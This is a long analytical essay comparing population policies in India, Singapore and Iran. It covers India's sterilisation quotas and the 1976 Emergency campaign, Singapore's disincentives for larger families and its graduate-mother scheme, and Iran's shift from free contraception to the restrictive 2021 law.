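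S. S. Krishnakumar, the chief administrator of Ernakulam district in Kerala, ran vasectomy camps as festivals. The first, in December 1970, offered publicity, free transport, gifts and 86 rupees, and its surgeons performed more than 15,000 vasectomies in a month. Surgeons at the second, in July 1971, performed more than 63,000, and the payment rose to 114 rupees. Most men who came to such camps were labourers earning less than 100 rupees a month. Vasectomies fell sharply when the government ran short of money in the mid-1970s and withdrew the payments, which is good evidence that many of these men had agreed to the operation for the money. At one camp in Uttar Pradesh, the authorities also sent police vehicles to find patients.

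The camps were part of a quota system. The family planning department worked from a goal for the national birth rate to calculate how many operations each state had to perform, then divided that number among districts, health centres and individual workers. Gulhati cites research from 1974, the year before the Emergency, on workers who lost pay or their jobs for missing a quota. They responded by finding whoever was easiest to recruit. In seven districts of Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69, 62% of vasectomy patients had a wife aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. In another district, the records showed that 14% of patients were over 50, but a researcher who checked in person found that 49% were. As in China's 1983 drive, many of the operations that counted towards the targets probably prevented few births.

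Kerala and Mysore also began to penalise larger families by ending maternity leave for government employees with three or more children. Sripati Chandrasekhar, who became the minister responsible for family planning in 1967, wanted to make sterilisation compulsory for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused.

### The policy of April 1976

Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966, declared a state of emergency in June 1975. A court had just found her guilty of malpractice in the 1971 election, and the opposition was demanding that she resign. Her government arrested thousands of people, many without charge.

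Sterilisations did not surge at once. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a parliamentary answer, puts the target for the year to March 1976 at 2,485,000 and the number performed at 2,624,755. That was fewer than the 3.1 million of 1972–73, when India was still a working democracy.

The change came with Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's younger son. He held no government office, but he led the youth wing of Congress, the ruling party, and in February 1976 he announced his own programme, with family planning at the top. Officials who opposed him risked a transfer to a bad post or indefinite detention. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power*, a study based on a later judicial inquiry, adds that he had most influence in northern states, where his mother had chosen the chief ministers.

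In April 1976 the health minister, Karan Singh, announced a National Population Policy. He had told a United Nations conference in 1974 that development was the best contraceptive, but in *Population Policy Statement by Dr. Karan Singh* he called waiting for education and economic growth "not a practical solution". He ruled out a national law on compulsory sterilisation "at least for the time being", but only because much of the country lacked the doctors and administrators to carry it out. States that felt ready could pass their own laws, and Singh advised them to set the limit at three children.

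The policy also raised the payment to 150 rupees for people with up to two children, 100 for those with three and 70 for those with four or more. This gave recruiters a reason to look for younger couples. Singh also tied 8% of the central aid for states' development plans to their family planning results. Every ministry had to promote small families.

Maharashtra's legislature passed a compulsory sterilisation bill in August, but the president never signed it. The state's health minister said, "We have tried every trick in the book", but the survey from Uttar Pradesh shows that they had not, because most of the villages surveyed had never had reliable visits from a trained worker.

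The central government's target for 1976–77 was 4,255,500 sterilisations. Chief ministers competed to promise more, and their targets totalled about nine million. Uttar Pradesh, which had performed 128,000 operations the year before, raised its target from 400,000 to 1.5 million. The official result was 8,132,209, nearly double the central target, although Sreenivas gives 8.2 million and some scholars 8.3 million. In September 1976 alone, surgeons sterilised 1.7 million people, as many as in an average year of the previous decade, according to Davidson Gwatkin's figures, cited in Scott's *Gender and Power*. About three-quarters of the patients that year were men, since a vasectomy is quicker than a tubectomy and needs less aftercare.

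### How the pressure travelled down

No state had enough health workers to reach such numbers, so the states drafted other public employees. Bihar enlisted teachers, supply inspectors and municipal staff. Andhra Pradesh told each teacher to bring in 20 people a year for sterilisation, and Haryana set a target of 15 a month for every worker, whatever their job. Uttar Pradesh made recruitment part of every civil servant's duties, and those who failed could lose salary. Rajasthan included the results in the confidential reports that decided promotions. Haryana also ordered its own employees with three or more children to have the operation by the end of October, and refused to exempt those whose wives had an IUD. These couples were already avoiding births, so exempting them would have had little effect on the birth rate, but it would have reduced the number of sterilisations officials could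 report.

Suppose that Joseph, the father of two from the first section, had taught at a primary school in Bihar that autumn. The state would have stopped his salary if he missed his sterilisation quota. He could have had a vasectomy himself, but that would have counted only once towards the quota. His pupils' parents would have been the easiest people to reach. One teacher in Delhi announced that pupils would fail their exams unless their parents handed over sterilisation certificates. Joseph might also have bought certificates from a middleman, who had got them from poorer people.

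The anthropologist Emma Tarlo found this trade when she interviewed residents of a Delhi neighbourhood. They had needed sterilisation certificates to get housing plots, rations, hospital care, and water and electricity connections. Anyone with money or authority could pass the demand on to somebody weaker, until it reached people who could meet it only by being sterilised themselves. Tarlo noticed that many of them never mentioned whether they had wanted more children.

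The police used force more directly. In Karnataka, they arrested beggars under an anti-begging law and sent them to be sterilised. In Muzaffarnagar, where people rioted against the campaign in October 1976, officers seized rickshaw drivers and stallholders for vasectomies. Two days later, while the riots continued, they rounded up more "volunteers", including two men over 75 and two boys under 18.

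Late that year, officials cut off the electricity to Uttawar, a village in Haryana that had refused to cooperate, and invented firearms charges. Armed police with tear gas then surrounded the village, and surgeons sterilised about 180 of its men. A doctor at first refused to operate on one man because he had only a daughter, but gave way to the police. In 1960 the people of Mahomedpur had feared that outsiders would stop them having children, and in Uttawar officials did this by force.

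With the press censored, people now relied on rumour. Gwatkin argues that probably millions of people believed a trip to the next village could end in sterilisation, whatever the true risk. Men slept in the fields, and families avoided hospitals and schools.

The later inquiry received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. These figures leave out any cases that went unreported. In 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the records separate forced operations from voluntary ones, and the Ministry of Home Affairs replied only with totals. The totals are also doubtful, because staff who feared for their salaries had reason to inflate them. Gulhati wondered at the time whether the whole increase "really took place".

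### A break with the past, or its completion?

After the Emergency, the new government appointed the Shah Commission, led by a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses of power. The commission treated the sterilisations as an excess that departed from a previously voluntary programme. *Theorizing the Relation between State Capacity and Symbolic Power* likewise describes a policy of persuasion that Sanjay Gandhi's circle "reversed to coercion".

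Most historians of the programme trace the coercion of 1976 to earlier policy. Marika Vicziany called the programme's voluntarism a myth in 1982, pointing to the payments, the landlords who acted as motivators and the officials who arrived with the mobile clinics. Matthew Connelly traces the programme to an international movement that began long before independence. In 1970 the Ford Foundation, which had advised India's government since the 1950s, sent it a report that speculated about compulsory sterilisation. Williams argues in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014) that officials already saw family planning as a technical fix for poverty, and that Indira Gandhi's anti-poverty drive during the Emergency gave it new force. She says the talk of "excess" made people forget this motive. Sreenivas calls the Emergency a culmination, because the targets, motivators and camps were in place before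 it began.

They are right about the means, since the fired workers and the famine payments contradict the Shah Commission's picture of a voluntary programme. But the old system would not necessarily have produced eight million operations in a year by itself. Around 1967, people and ministers could still refuse. Loop insertions collapsed when women turned against the device, and the cabinet rejected Chandrasekhar's plan for compulsion. In 1976 a man who refused could lose his rations or his job, with little hope of help from a court or a newspaper.

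Emergency rule alone did not cause the surge either, since sterilisation numbers stayed ordinary for most of its first year. The surge began after Sanjay Gandhi and the April policy put new pressure on a ten-year-old quota system, at a time when hardly anyone could safely object. Political will seems to have been the last missing element, and it is the subject of Gwatkin's 1979 article on the campaign, *Political Will and Family Planning*.

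### The election of 1977

In January 1977 Indira Gandhi called an election and released most of her jailed opponents. They campaigned against the sterilisations, with a slogan that translates roughly as "Get rid of Indira and save your penis". Bansi Lal, a close associate of Sanjay Gandhi and former chief minister of Haryana, asked voters there for forgiveness. In March Congress lost its majority for the first time since independence, and Indira Gandhi lost her seat.

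According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, the forced sterilisations did more to decide the result than the Emergency's other abuses. Connelly sees the vote as a rejection of population control itself. The regional pattern gives both views some support. The table compares the official sterilisation figures with Gulhati's estimates of the number of couples of reproductive age. He rounded these estimates to the nearest million, so the third column is approximate.

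| State | Operations in 1976–77 | As % of central target | Couples per operation | Congress seats in 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 1,001,000 | 374 | 9 | Lost nearly all |
| Punjab | 139,905 | 301 | 14 | Lost all |
| Uttar Pradesh | 837,000 | 209 | 20 | Lost all |
| Rajasthan | 364,760 | 208 | 14 | Lost nearly all |
| Andhra Pradesh | 741,713 | 185 | 12 | Gained |
| Tamil Nadu | 569,756 | 114 | 14 | Gained |
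| Kerala | 206,600 | 93 | 15 | Gained |

Congress did worst where states overshot their targets most, but the number of operations does not explain the result. Surgeons sterilised about one person for every 12 couples in Andhra Pradesh, where Congress gained seats, and one for every 20 in Uttar Pradesh, where it lost them all. Voters may have been reacting more to how officials recruited people than to how many they recruited. Sanjay Gandhi's allies also had the most power in the north, so we cannot use the figures to separate anger about sterilisation from anger about arrests and demolished slums. Congress probably lost a great many votes in the north because of sterilisation, but it is hard to show that sterilisation alone lost it the election.

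The vote stopped the campaign, but it was a fragile check. Indira Gandhi chose the date, and she called the election because she expected a divided opposition to lose. No protest had come close to forcing her to call it. Voters returned her to power in 1980, and in 1983 she received the United Nations Population Award. The Shah Commission's findings led to no trials, because the Supreme Court ruled that the special courts for them had no legal basis. Gandhi also tried to recall copies of the commission's report.

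The new Janata government said it was "totally against any legislation for compulsory sterilization", according to the policy text in NPTEL's *Revision by Janata Party*. It renamed the programme "family welfare" but kept the payments as compensation for travel and lost wages. Sterilisations fell below a million in 1977–78, and women made up more than 80% of the patients.

Sreenivas argues that politicians and journalists had come to identify the abuse with vasectomy. Surgeons had also sterilised about two million women in 1976–77, but their cases drew less attention, and the programme could continue sterilising women with little challenge. Targets remained until the 1990s, and female sterilisation became the most common form of contraception among Indian women. Deepa Dhanraj's 1991 documentary *Something Like a War* shows an attendant holding a patient's mouth shut while the surgeon boasts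 that he can finish the operation in 45 seconds.

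## How far did Singapore go with penalties and rewards, and why did it turn back?

Singapore's total fertility rate dropped from 4.66 in 1965 to 2.07 in 1975, just below replacement level, according to AWARE's *Population Position Paper 1988* (1988), a critique of government policy by a women's organisation. The government relied on publicity, fees and lost benefits, and never sent police to take people to be sterilised. But it offered to cancel some penalties if a parent agreed to the operation. In 1984 it began to treat mothers differently according to their education, and by 1987 it was asking people to have more children.

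### From volunteers to "stop at two"

The campaign began as charity. After the Japanese occupation, volunteers at free food centres decided that poor parents needed contraception as well as meals, and in 1949 volunteers, doctors and social workers founded the Singapore Family Planning Association. *The Early Days of Family Planning in Singapore* (Kee, 2022) describes strong demand. One mother of 20, whose husband was out of work, pleaded with the doctors to "do something to stop it all". By 1965 the association had grown from three clinics to 34 and still could not meet demand.

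The government's Family Planning and Population Board took over the clinics in January 1966, five months after independence. Suga (2021) explains in *シンガポールにおける人口政策の展開*, a Japanese-language history of the policy, that the board had numerical targets from the start. The first five-year plan aimed to recruit 180,000 women and cut the birth rate to 20 per 1,000 people by 1970. The board recruited about 157,000, and the rate fell to 22.1.

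The board first promoted the IUD, as India did. Women heard that the device could travel to the lungs or the mouth, and many came to the clinics to have it removed. The board then offered a "menu card" of methods, from pills and condoms to the rhythm method, and women liked this better. Indian officials responded to similar refusals by relying more on sterilisation.

By the early 1970s the postwar baby boomers were marrying, and the birth rate rose slightly. In 1972 the board replaced its general advice about small families with advice to have no more than two children. Its best-known poster, "Girl or Boy, Two Is Enough", showed two girls sharing an apple, because many parents kept trying for a son. Joshua Lee (2018), in *Getting S'poreans to 'Stop at Two' children was easy*, notes that the health minister was most concerned about poorer and older women with several children, who made little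 use of the clinics.

The board also promoted sterilisation, which from 1974 cost S$5 for anyone with at least two children. Some nurses urged mothers to have it while they were still in the maternity ward. One mother complained of a nurse who "keeps on harping on the advantages of sterilisation" before she had recovered from the birth. A father of three recalled getting disapproving looks whenever he took his children out.

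### What a third child cost

The government began adding penalties in the late 1960s and tightened most of them in August 1973. The dates in the table come mainly from Suga; some other accounts differ by a year or more.

| Rule | Start | Best described as |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery fees rise with each child | 1969, steeper from 1973 | Disincentive, and pressure on the poor |
| Eight weeks' paid maternity leave for the first two births only | 1973 (first three births from 1968) | Disincentive |
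| No income tax relief for fourth and later children | 1973 | Disincentive |
| No priority for large families in public housing | 1973 | End of an incentive |
| Fourth and later children have low priority for the primary school of their choice, unless a parent is sterilised | 1973–74 | Pressure, through the child |
| Low-paid foreign workers whom officials have refused permission to marry a citizen may marry if they accept sterilisation after a second child | 1976 | Coercion |

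Suppose Ana and Joseph had lived in Singapore in 1975, each earning S$200 a month and expecting their third child. They would have kept their tax relief and school priority, because those penalties began with the fourth child. But Ana would have lost eight weeks' paid leave, worth about S$370 or 15% of her yearly pay, and the delivery would have cost more than her second. If she had no paid job, the higher fee would have been the main cost.

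With a fourth child, she would have lost the same leave again. The delivery fee was also higher than for the third child, by S$120 in the class C wards that poorer patients used and by S$60 in the better wards. These sums are far smaller than China's later fines of two to seven years' income. Ana and Joseph could also avoid some of the penalties through sterilisation. The hospital waived the delivery fee for poorer mothers who accepted the operation within six months of a fourth or later birth, and it also restored the child's school priority.

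### Did parents still have a choice?

The government argued that it had stopped rewarding people for having large families. *Incentives and Disincentives* (2017), a chapter by the demographer Saw Swee-Hock, quotes the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, complaining in 1963 that larger families got more housing points, welfare and tax relief. The government was rewarding large families while discouraging them. Parents could still have as many children as they liked. *Fertility Policies and Programmes* (2015), another chapter by Saw, describes the 1968 limit on maternity leave as "discouraging rather than prohibiting large families".

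This is a good defence of the housing changes. Until 1968 a household needed five members to qualify for a public flat, so a couple with two children could not apply. But the argument is a poor defence of the delivery fees, because there is no obvious reason for a fourth birth to cost a hospital S$120 more than a third. It also does not justify making a child's schooling depend on a parent's operation.

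Critics could answer that the choice was much more expensive for the poor. Poor families paid the larger fee increase out of smaller incomes, and they had stronger reasons to want children. Researchers who interviewed families in the mid-1970s found that working-class parents with insecure jobs saw children as their "main security in the future". One said, "I can't afford to think of the future. I just live on and see." Kee reports that the penalties did little to deter such families, so they were likely to pay them. The policy therefore took money from the households that the posters promised to make better off.

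Most couples could afford to ignore these disincentives, but they were closer to coercion for a poor mother whose bill would be cancelled only if she had surgery, especially if the state already owed her an affordable delivery. The marriage rule is the clearest case, because a government has no right to withhold marriage until someone agrees to an operation. That made the rule a threat, even though officials presented it as a concession. It applied to foreigners, who could not vote against it.

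### Graduate mothers and cheap labour

By the early 1980s Lee Kuan Yew was worried about which women were having children. In his National Day speech, *Talent for the Future* (1983), he cited census figures showing that women aged 35 to 39 with no education had 3.5 children on average, while those with a university or similar qualification had 1.65. He used research on identical twins to argue that "80 per cent is nature" in a person's performance. If graduates did not replace themselves, he said, Singapore would lose the equivalent of about 400 of its 2,000 graduates a year, and "levels of competence will decline".

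The argument was for eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who has children. Lee's own speech contained evidence against it. He said that most girls had no education before 1960, and that many of the brightest students since then had parents who never went to school. The women in his figures were born in the early 1940s, so most grew up before schooling was universal, and their lack of qualifications showed very little about their ability. The twin research concerned differences between individuals, so it could not show that graduates' children would do better than others given the same upbringing.

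In 1984 the government introduced the Graduate Mothers Scheme, which gave the children of graduates with three or more children priority in school registration. Educated working mothers got more tax relief, and a new state agency, the Social Development Unit, tried to find husbands for graduate women. The government offered women with little education and low incomes S$10,000 to have their tubes tied, according to openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore*. A woman taking home S$300 a month, AWARE's example of a low wage, would have needed almost three years to earn that.

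The payment was an offer rather than a threat, but it was still a serious warning sign, because it was large and the government chose the recipients for their poverty and lack of schooling. Suga also reports that two scholars suggested the measures were meant to preserve the ethnic balance, since Chinese Singaporeans tended to have more education and fewer children than Malays. The government later denied that its population policy favoured any race.

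### What the voters stopped

Many women objected to the scheme, including some it would have benefited, and openDemocracy links it to emigration by educated people. In the December 1984 election, the ruling People's Action Party's vote share fell by more than ten percentage points to below 70%, its worst result since 1963. *Parliamentary General Election 1984*, an online election history, reports that people believed the scheme was a major reason. The result can't show how many votes the party lost because of the scheme, and the party stayed firmly in power. The government nevertheless withdrew the school-priority rule in 1985.

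The election stopped the most visible privilege for graduates, but measures that mainly affected poor women survived. The government raised delivery fees for poorer women having a third or later child from 1 March 1985, less than three months after the vote, according to Saw's *Population Policies and Programmes in Singapore* (2016). Tax benefits continued to depend on the mother's education until the government removed that condition in 2004.

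### Why the penalties never became force

Fertility reached replacement level in 1975, which removed one motive for going further. The third five-year plan, unlike the first two, set no target for births or recruits. Even so, the marriage rule began in January 1976, and the two-child campaign continued for another eleven years.

The Civil Service College's *Phases of Singapores Demographic Development Post World War II* notes that fertility had begun to fall before the official programme. It had dropped to 3.07 by 1970, before most of the penalties. AWARE cites research that attributes most of the decline to economic development. The penalties may have sped it up, but many couples were already moving towards smaller families. The government met far less resistance than China's did from villagers who expected to starve in old age without a son.

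The state could also reach almost everyone through ordinary services. One government hospital, Kandang Kerbau, delivered 39,835 babies in 1966, according to the Singapore Women's Hall of Fame's *Our Perplexing Population Problem*. Singapore recorded 55,725 births in total the year before. A clerk could therefore penalise a large family by adding a line to the hospital bill, whereas a Chinese village official had to find the pregnant woman and confront her relatives. This reach would also have made force easier, so it explains how the government could manage without force better than it explains why the government chose to.

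Staff also seem to have been under less pressure. The programme had national targets, but neither Kee nor Suga mentions nurses losing pay or jobs for missing a personal quota, as health workers did in India. Patients complained that nurses were tactless, not that nurses tricked or seized them.

Elections probably mattered less during the 1970s. The government had imposed its main penalties by 1973, and the ruling party did not suffer a comparable setback until it favoured graduates over everyone else. Public opinion may have restrained Lee even without an election. In 1983 he said it was too late to send women back to being primarily mothers, because "our women will not stand for it". But the growing demand for small families and the absence of personal quotas seem to better explain why the government did not use force in the 1970s, when the temptation would have been greatest.

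### "Have three or more, if you can afford it"

The total fertility rate fell to 1.42 in 1986, and the government closed the Family Planning and Population Board that year. In March 1987 the deputy prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, announced the new slogan, "Have three or more, if you can afford it". He warned that by 2030 there would be two young people to support each old person, down from nine in 1987. He also promised that no later change of policy would trap parents who now had a third child.

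The new measures were mostly tax rebates, childcare subsidies and help with housing. AWARE objected that tax breaks gave the most help to families who needed it least. The government also remained selective about which women it wanted to have more children. From October 1987, married women with some education and fewer than three children received counselling before and after an abortion, while less educated women received it only afterwards. Abortion remained legal, so the counselling beforehand was still persuasion.

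Some old penalties lasted for decades. In 2007 a woman expecting her fourth child found that the delivery would cost S$2,840, compared with S$2,210 for any of her first three. The health ministry replied in *Delivery fees are subsidised though lower for higher birth order* (2007) that lower subsidies for later births would "reinforce the message" that couples should have the children they can afford.

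By then the government was also paying for births. The Baby Bonus of 2001 gave parents cash for a second or third child and matched their savings for the child's care and education. By 2015 it covered every child, with S$8,000 in cash for each of the first two and S$10,000 for each later one, the same amount, before inflation, that the state had once offered a poor woman to be sterilised. In February 2025 the government added grants and credits worth up to S$16,000 for each third or later child, but an expert quoted in The Straits Times' *Will Singapore’s new Large Families Scheme spur more couples to have baby* (2025) doubted that this would sway couples who wanted fewer than three. Between 2004 and 2024, the share of ever-married women in their forties with at least three children fell from 33.5% to 18%.

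Goh had said that Singaporeans would be replacing themselves by 1995 if the policy worked. Births rose around 1987, partly because couples changed the timing of their births, but the recovery did not last. Theresa Tan (2026), in *Singapore births fall to lowest since independence*, reports a total fertility rate of 0.87 for 2025 and 29,864 births, 11.4% fewer than in 2024. In the foreword to Saw's book, the sociologist Craig Calhoun suggests that raising fertility has been harder than lowering it because Singaporeans came to invest heavily in a small number of children. The government had told them to do this in its posters, though better schooling and jobs for women also encouraged it.

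In August 2026 the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised nearly S$70,000 in direct help for every Singaporean child, along with more childcare leave and lower preschool fees (Ng, *NDR 2026*, 2026). The package includes a S$10,000 Baby Gift and S$32,000 in Child Credits for children born from April 2027 (Christine Tan, *NDR 2026*, 2026). Unlike the Baby Bonus, it gives a first child as much as a fourth (CNA, *NDR 2026*, 2026). The government's next recommendations will cover work-life balance and stress over education (CNA, *Next phase of marriage and parenthood recommendations to cover work-life balance*, 2026).

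## How did Iran go from promoting contraception to restricting it?

Iran has reversed its population policy three times since the 1960s, according to *A pronatalist turn in population policies in Iran* (Asadisarvestani and Sobotka, 2023). The Shah's government promoted contraception, and the revolutionaries of 1979 dropped that policy. The Islamic Republic they founded resumed it in 1989, then began trying to raise births in about 2012. The campaign for smaller families relied mostly on free services and advice, and fertility fell below replacement level in about ten years. The campaign for larger families began with speeches and had turned to criminal law by 2021, but it has so far failed.

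### The Shah, the revolution and the 1986 census

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi started the first national family planning programme in 1967. *The gap between desired and expected fertility among women in Iran*, a study of women in Tehran, puts the total fertility rate at around 7.7 in 1966 and 6.0 in 1976. From 1976, a woman could also end a pregnancy in the first twelve weeks if a doctor accepted her reasons, according to Rahbari (2025) in *Reproductive Biopolitics, Demographic Anxieties, and Access to Safe Abortion*. Two years later, the Shah banned abortion to win over the clerics who were helping to lead an uprising against him, but they still overthrew him.

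The new government suspended the programme, promoted early marriage and large families as Islamic values, and paid child subsidies to poor households. Its leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, spoke of an army of 20 million, and the war with Iraq from 1980 made a large population seem even more useful. But four months after the revolution, Khomeini had ruled that couples could use modern contraceptives, which probably made the later return to family planning easier.

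Fertility rose to about seven children per woman by 1986. That year's census showed the population growing by 3.9% a year, fast enough to double in about 18 years. When the war ended in 1988, huge numbers of young people were out of work, and expert advisers persuaded the religious leadership that the country needed fewer births.

### Free contraceptives and a penalty for the fourth child

The 1989 programme, whose slogan was "Fewer children, better life", relied on health houses, the small village clinics that were often the only medical service nearby. They gave out free contraceptives and advice. The state also offered free condoms and subsidised vasectomies, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. Officials asked senior clerics who had called birth control un-Islamic to change their rulings. Couples had to attend a class on contraception before they could marry, but they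 were free to ignore what they heard.

Parliament added a penalty in 1993. Under the Government of Iran's *Law of 23 May 1993 pertaining to population and family planning*, benefits that depended on the number of children no longer covered a fourth or later child born at least a year after the law passed. Insured women had to pay for their own maternity leave for such a birth. The government was to spend the savings on teaching family planning in schools and universities and on programmes by the state broadcaster.

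Suppose Ana and Joseph had lived in an Iranian village in 1995 with three children. The health worker would have offered Ana free pills, and Joseph could have had a cheap vasectomy. If they had a fourth child, they would have lost some benefits for that child. The loss would have hurt a poor family most, but the policy was milder than Singapore's because it did not restore the benefits if Joseph was sterilised.

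*Rejuvenating the Iranian Population* (2022), a guide by the women's rights organisation Femena, says the programme worked "without coercion". Femena is a harsh critic of the government and has no obvious reason to flatter it, although praising the old programme does make the new law look worse. Better evidence is that Iranians kept having small families after the state began promoting large ones, which suggests that the programme had helped them do what they wanted.

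### How much of the fall did the programme cause?

The first three figures below come from the Tehran study. The 2002 figure is a United Nations estimate that Nicholas Eberstadt cites in the Middle East Forum's *Iran's Seemingly Unstoppable Birth Slump*, and the later ones come from Iranian statistics and officials.

| Year | Children per woman | Policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | About 7.7 | No national programme yet |
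| 1976 | About 6.0 | The Shah's programme |
| 1986 | About 7 | Large families encouraged |
| 2002 | 1.8 | Free contraceptives, small families encouraged |
| 2020 | 1.7 | Large families encouraged, free contraceptives withdrawn |
| Year to March 2024 | 1.6 | 2021 law in force |
| Year to March 2025 | 1.44 | 2021 law in force |
| Year to March 2026 | 1.34–1.35 | 2021 law in force |

Scholars agree that the fall in fertility after 1986 was extraordinary, but explain it differently. The Tehran study calls the programme one of the most successful in the developing world. Eberstadt stresses that Iran, unlike East Asia when its birth rates collapsed, was not modernising exceptionally fast, so development alone is a weak explanation. Others also point to women's schooling, changing ideas about women's roles and economic hardship.

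These causes are hard to separate, because schools, clinics and contraceptives were spreading in the same years. The programme can't be the whole explanation, since the government also promoted contraception under the Shah, and fertility fell much more slowly then. Fertility also didn't recover when the free supplies stopped. Probably more couples wanted small families by the 1990s, and free contraceptives with clerical approval let them act on that wish quickly, especially in villages.

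### From speeches to cuts

Fertility had been below replacement for about a decade when Ali Khamenei, Khomeini's successor as supreme leader, said in 2011 that Iran had 75 million people and could have 150 million. The next year he called the promotion of family planning a "mistake". By February 2013 the clergy was campaigning for more births, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Iran urges young couples to have more babies*. The line "More children, better lives" appeared on billboards and in slogans, according to Women's eNews' *Fertility Push Viewed as Unsexy by Young Iranians* (2014).

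Officials disagreed about how to go further. The Iran Primer's *From Baby Boom to Baby Shortage* reports that some members of parliament wanted to criminalise permanent birth control, while health officials preferred incentives. In 2014 the government abolished the family planning budget and stopped providing free contraceptives to the general population. At the time it was still discussing payments such as gold coins for newborns, according to CBS News' *Iran considering different ways to boost dwindling birth rate*. The government had gone from speeches to cutting services in about three years, without first finding out whether generous support for parents would work.

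Ending free contraception could put pressure on people who relied on it, though the measure may look mild. A couple in Tehran could buy contraceptives, but a poor woman in a village might have had no other supplier. If the state owed her basic health care, the cut came close to a threat. An anonymous doctor told The Christian Science Monitor in *Iran ends free vasectomies with 'maximum-baby' push* that illegal abortions had already risen since vasectomies became expensive, though this was one doctor's impression.

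### The law of 2021

In November 2021 the Guardian Council, which vets Iranian legislation, approved the Youthful Population and Protection of the Family law for a seven-year trial. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that the law bars the public health system from giving out free contraceptives or sterilising people unless a pregnancy would threaten the woman's health. According to IranWire, later guidelines also forbade staff at health ministry hospitals from encouraging contraception.

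The law also bars doctors from recommending prenatal screening tests. They used to face penalties for failing to recommend them when they suspected an abnormality. A test is now allowed only if a parent asks for it, a doctor finds a high probability of serious harm, and the test itself does not endanger the fetus.

Abortion was already illegal in most cases. Since 2005 a woman had been able to end a pregnancy in the first four months if three specialists found that her life was in danger or that the fetus had a severe condition, and the state's forensic service confirmed their finding. The 2021 law gives the decision to a judge, sitting with a doctor and a forensic specialist, and the judge must refuse in cases of doubt. Rahbari adds that the father must now also consent, unless the woman's life is at risk.

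Article 59 orders the intelligence ministry and other security agencies to look for illegal abortions, sellers of abortion drugs and people who advocate illegal abortion. Under article 61, large-scale abortion counts as "corruption on earth", a crime that carries the death penalty. UN human rights experts (2021) called that article vague, and a midwife can't easily tell how many abortions could lead to a death sentence.

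The law requires the state broadcaster to make programmes that encourage childbearing and denounce staying single, having few children or having an abortion. It also bans cultural material that opposes the population policy. Even strongly biased films and television could have remained persuasion if the government had allowed opposing material.

The rewards are extensive on paper. The law's Persian text provides interest-free loans of 100 million rials for a first child, rising to 500 million for a fifth, and nine months of maternity leave on full pay. *More Iranian women forced into illegal abortions*, by Farhadi (2025), also lists 200 square metres of land for a third child and new vehicles for mothers of two. Under the law, families have to buy both, but on good terms. They pay for the land in instalments, at the cost of preparing it, and for the car at the factory price.

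Families can't claim the loans, land or cars if the father or child was born in a district where fertility is above 2.5 children per woman. Some critics suspect that the government is most worried about a shrinking Shia majority. The rule fits that suspicion, because fertility is high in some Sunni areas, but it would also save money where births are already plentiful.

### One apparatus, two goals

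The Islamic Republic reversed its policy by giving new instructions to institutions that already reached nearly everyone, so it did not need to build a new system.

| Institution | After 1989 | Under the pronatalist policy |
|---|---|---|
| Village health houses | Gave out free contraceptives | May not supply contraceptives |
| Classes for couples who marry | Taught contraception | Continue under a law meant to raise births |
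| Universities | Taught "Population and Family Planning" | Teach "Knowledge of Family and Population" |
| State broadcaster | Raised awareness of population growth | Must promote childbearing |
| Family benefits | Stopped at the fourth child | Grow with each child |

In 2022, Iran's family health clinics could no longer give women the free contraceptive pills they had once handed out. The health ministry had told them to advise women under 35 to wait only six months after giving birth before another pregnancy, and older women a year, according to Iran International. The law also requires the ministry to register every pregnancy, abortion and birth. Farhadi reports that laboratories must enter their patients' data online, so officials can trace a woman whose pregnancy did not end in a birth.

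Such records also have good uses. During the war with the United States and Israel in 2026, health workers contacted pregnant women directly to keep up their care, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's fertility rate falls to 1.35 as births drop below 900,000* (2026). But records that help midwives find women with risky pregnancies will also help officials find couples who are planning an abortion. In October 2024, the head of the ministry's population centre said staff were identifying such couples in hospitals and doctors' offices to dissuade them.

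### Ageing, soldiers and human rights

The government gives two main reasons for the policy, ageing and security. On current trends, people over 60 or so will make up almost a third of the population by 2051, and Iran Daily's *Demographic alarm grows as marriages, births fall, aging pressure mounts in Iran* reports that about 10% of Iranians already occupy some 40% of hospital beds. On security, Fatemeh Mohammadbeigi, a member of parliament, said in May 2026 that Iran needs at least five million active personnel to defend its borders. In November 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader, said that a larger young population would help the country resist "threats and malicious intentions of the enemy", according to Open Magazine's *Iran population crisis* (2026).

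The worry about ageing is reasonable, and Rahbari, who opposes the law, calls the concern over fertility justified. But children born now will not start work for about two decades. *Reframing policy responses to population aging in Iran*, a simulation study, finds that getting more women into paid work and raising productivity would help more than raising fertility. The law may make it harder for women to get paid work. Human Rights Watch points out that it gives mothers long leave and protects pregnant women from dismissal but does not stop employers from refusing to hire women.

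The UN experts said the law violates the rights to life, health, equality and free expression, and would force many women and girls to continue unwanted pregnancies. Forcing them to do so is coercion by Hardee and colleagues' definition. The experts also said that criminalising abortion does not reduce the number of women who seek one. This claim is more doubtful as a general rule, because Romania's ban sharply raised births for a short time.

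### Prosecutions, abortions and births

The head of Iran's forensic service counted 1,437 complaints about abortion in one year, about a third of which led to sentences, according to RFE/RL. It also reports that the authorities arrested a midwife in Qom and shut the midwife's clinic. Doctors who perform illegal abortions risk two to five years in prison and the permanent loss of their licence.

Official estimates of illegal abortions mostly run from 300,000 to 600,000 a year, so there was at most about one court sentence for every 600 abortions. Most women who end a pregnancy will never be taken to court, and the law probably works mainly by frightening doctors and midwives. Health ministry data cited by Farhadi suggest that about 60% of abortions take place at home with pills, often from the black market. The annual estimates are too rough to show whether the law has changed the number of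 abortions, and Femena notes that they vary with the politics of whoever publishes them.

The birth figures are much more reliable. Iran recorded 979,929 births in the year to March 2025, down 7.4% on the year before, according to Iran Daily's *'Serious alarm'*. The next year it recorded 892,268, a fall of about 16% in two years. Israel National News' *Births fall nearly 10% in Tehran Province as deaths rise* (2026) reports a further decline over the seven months from late March. Nearly all of those babies were conceived before the war began in February 2026.

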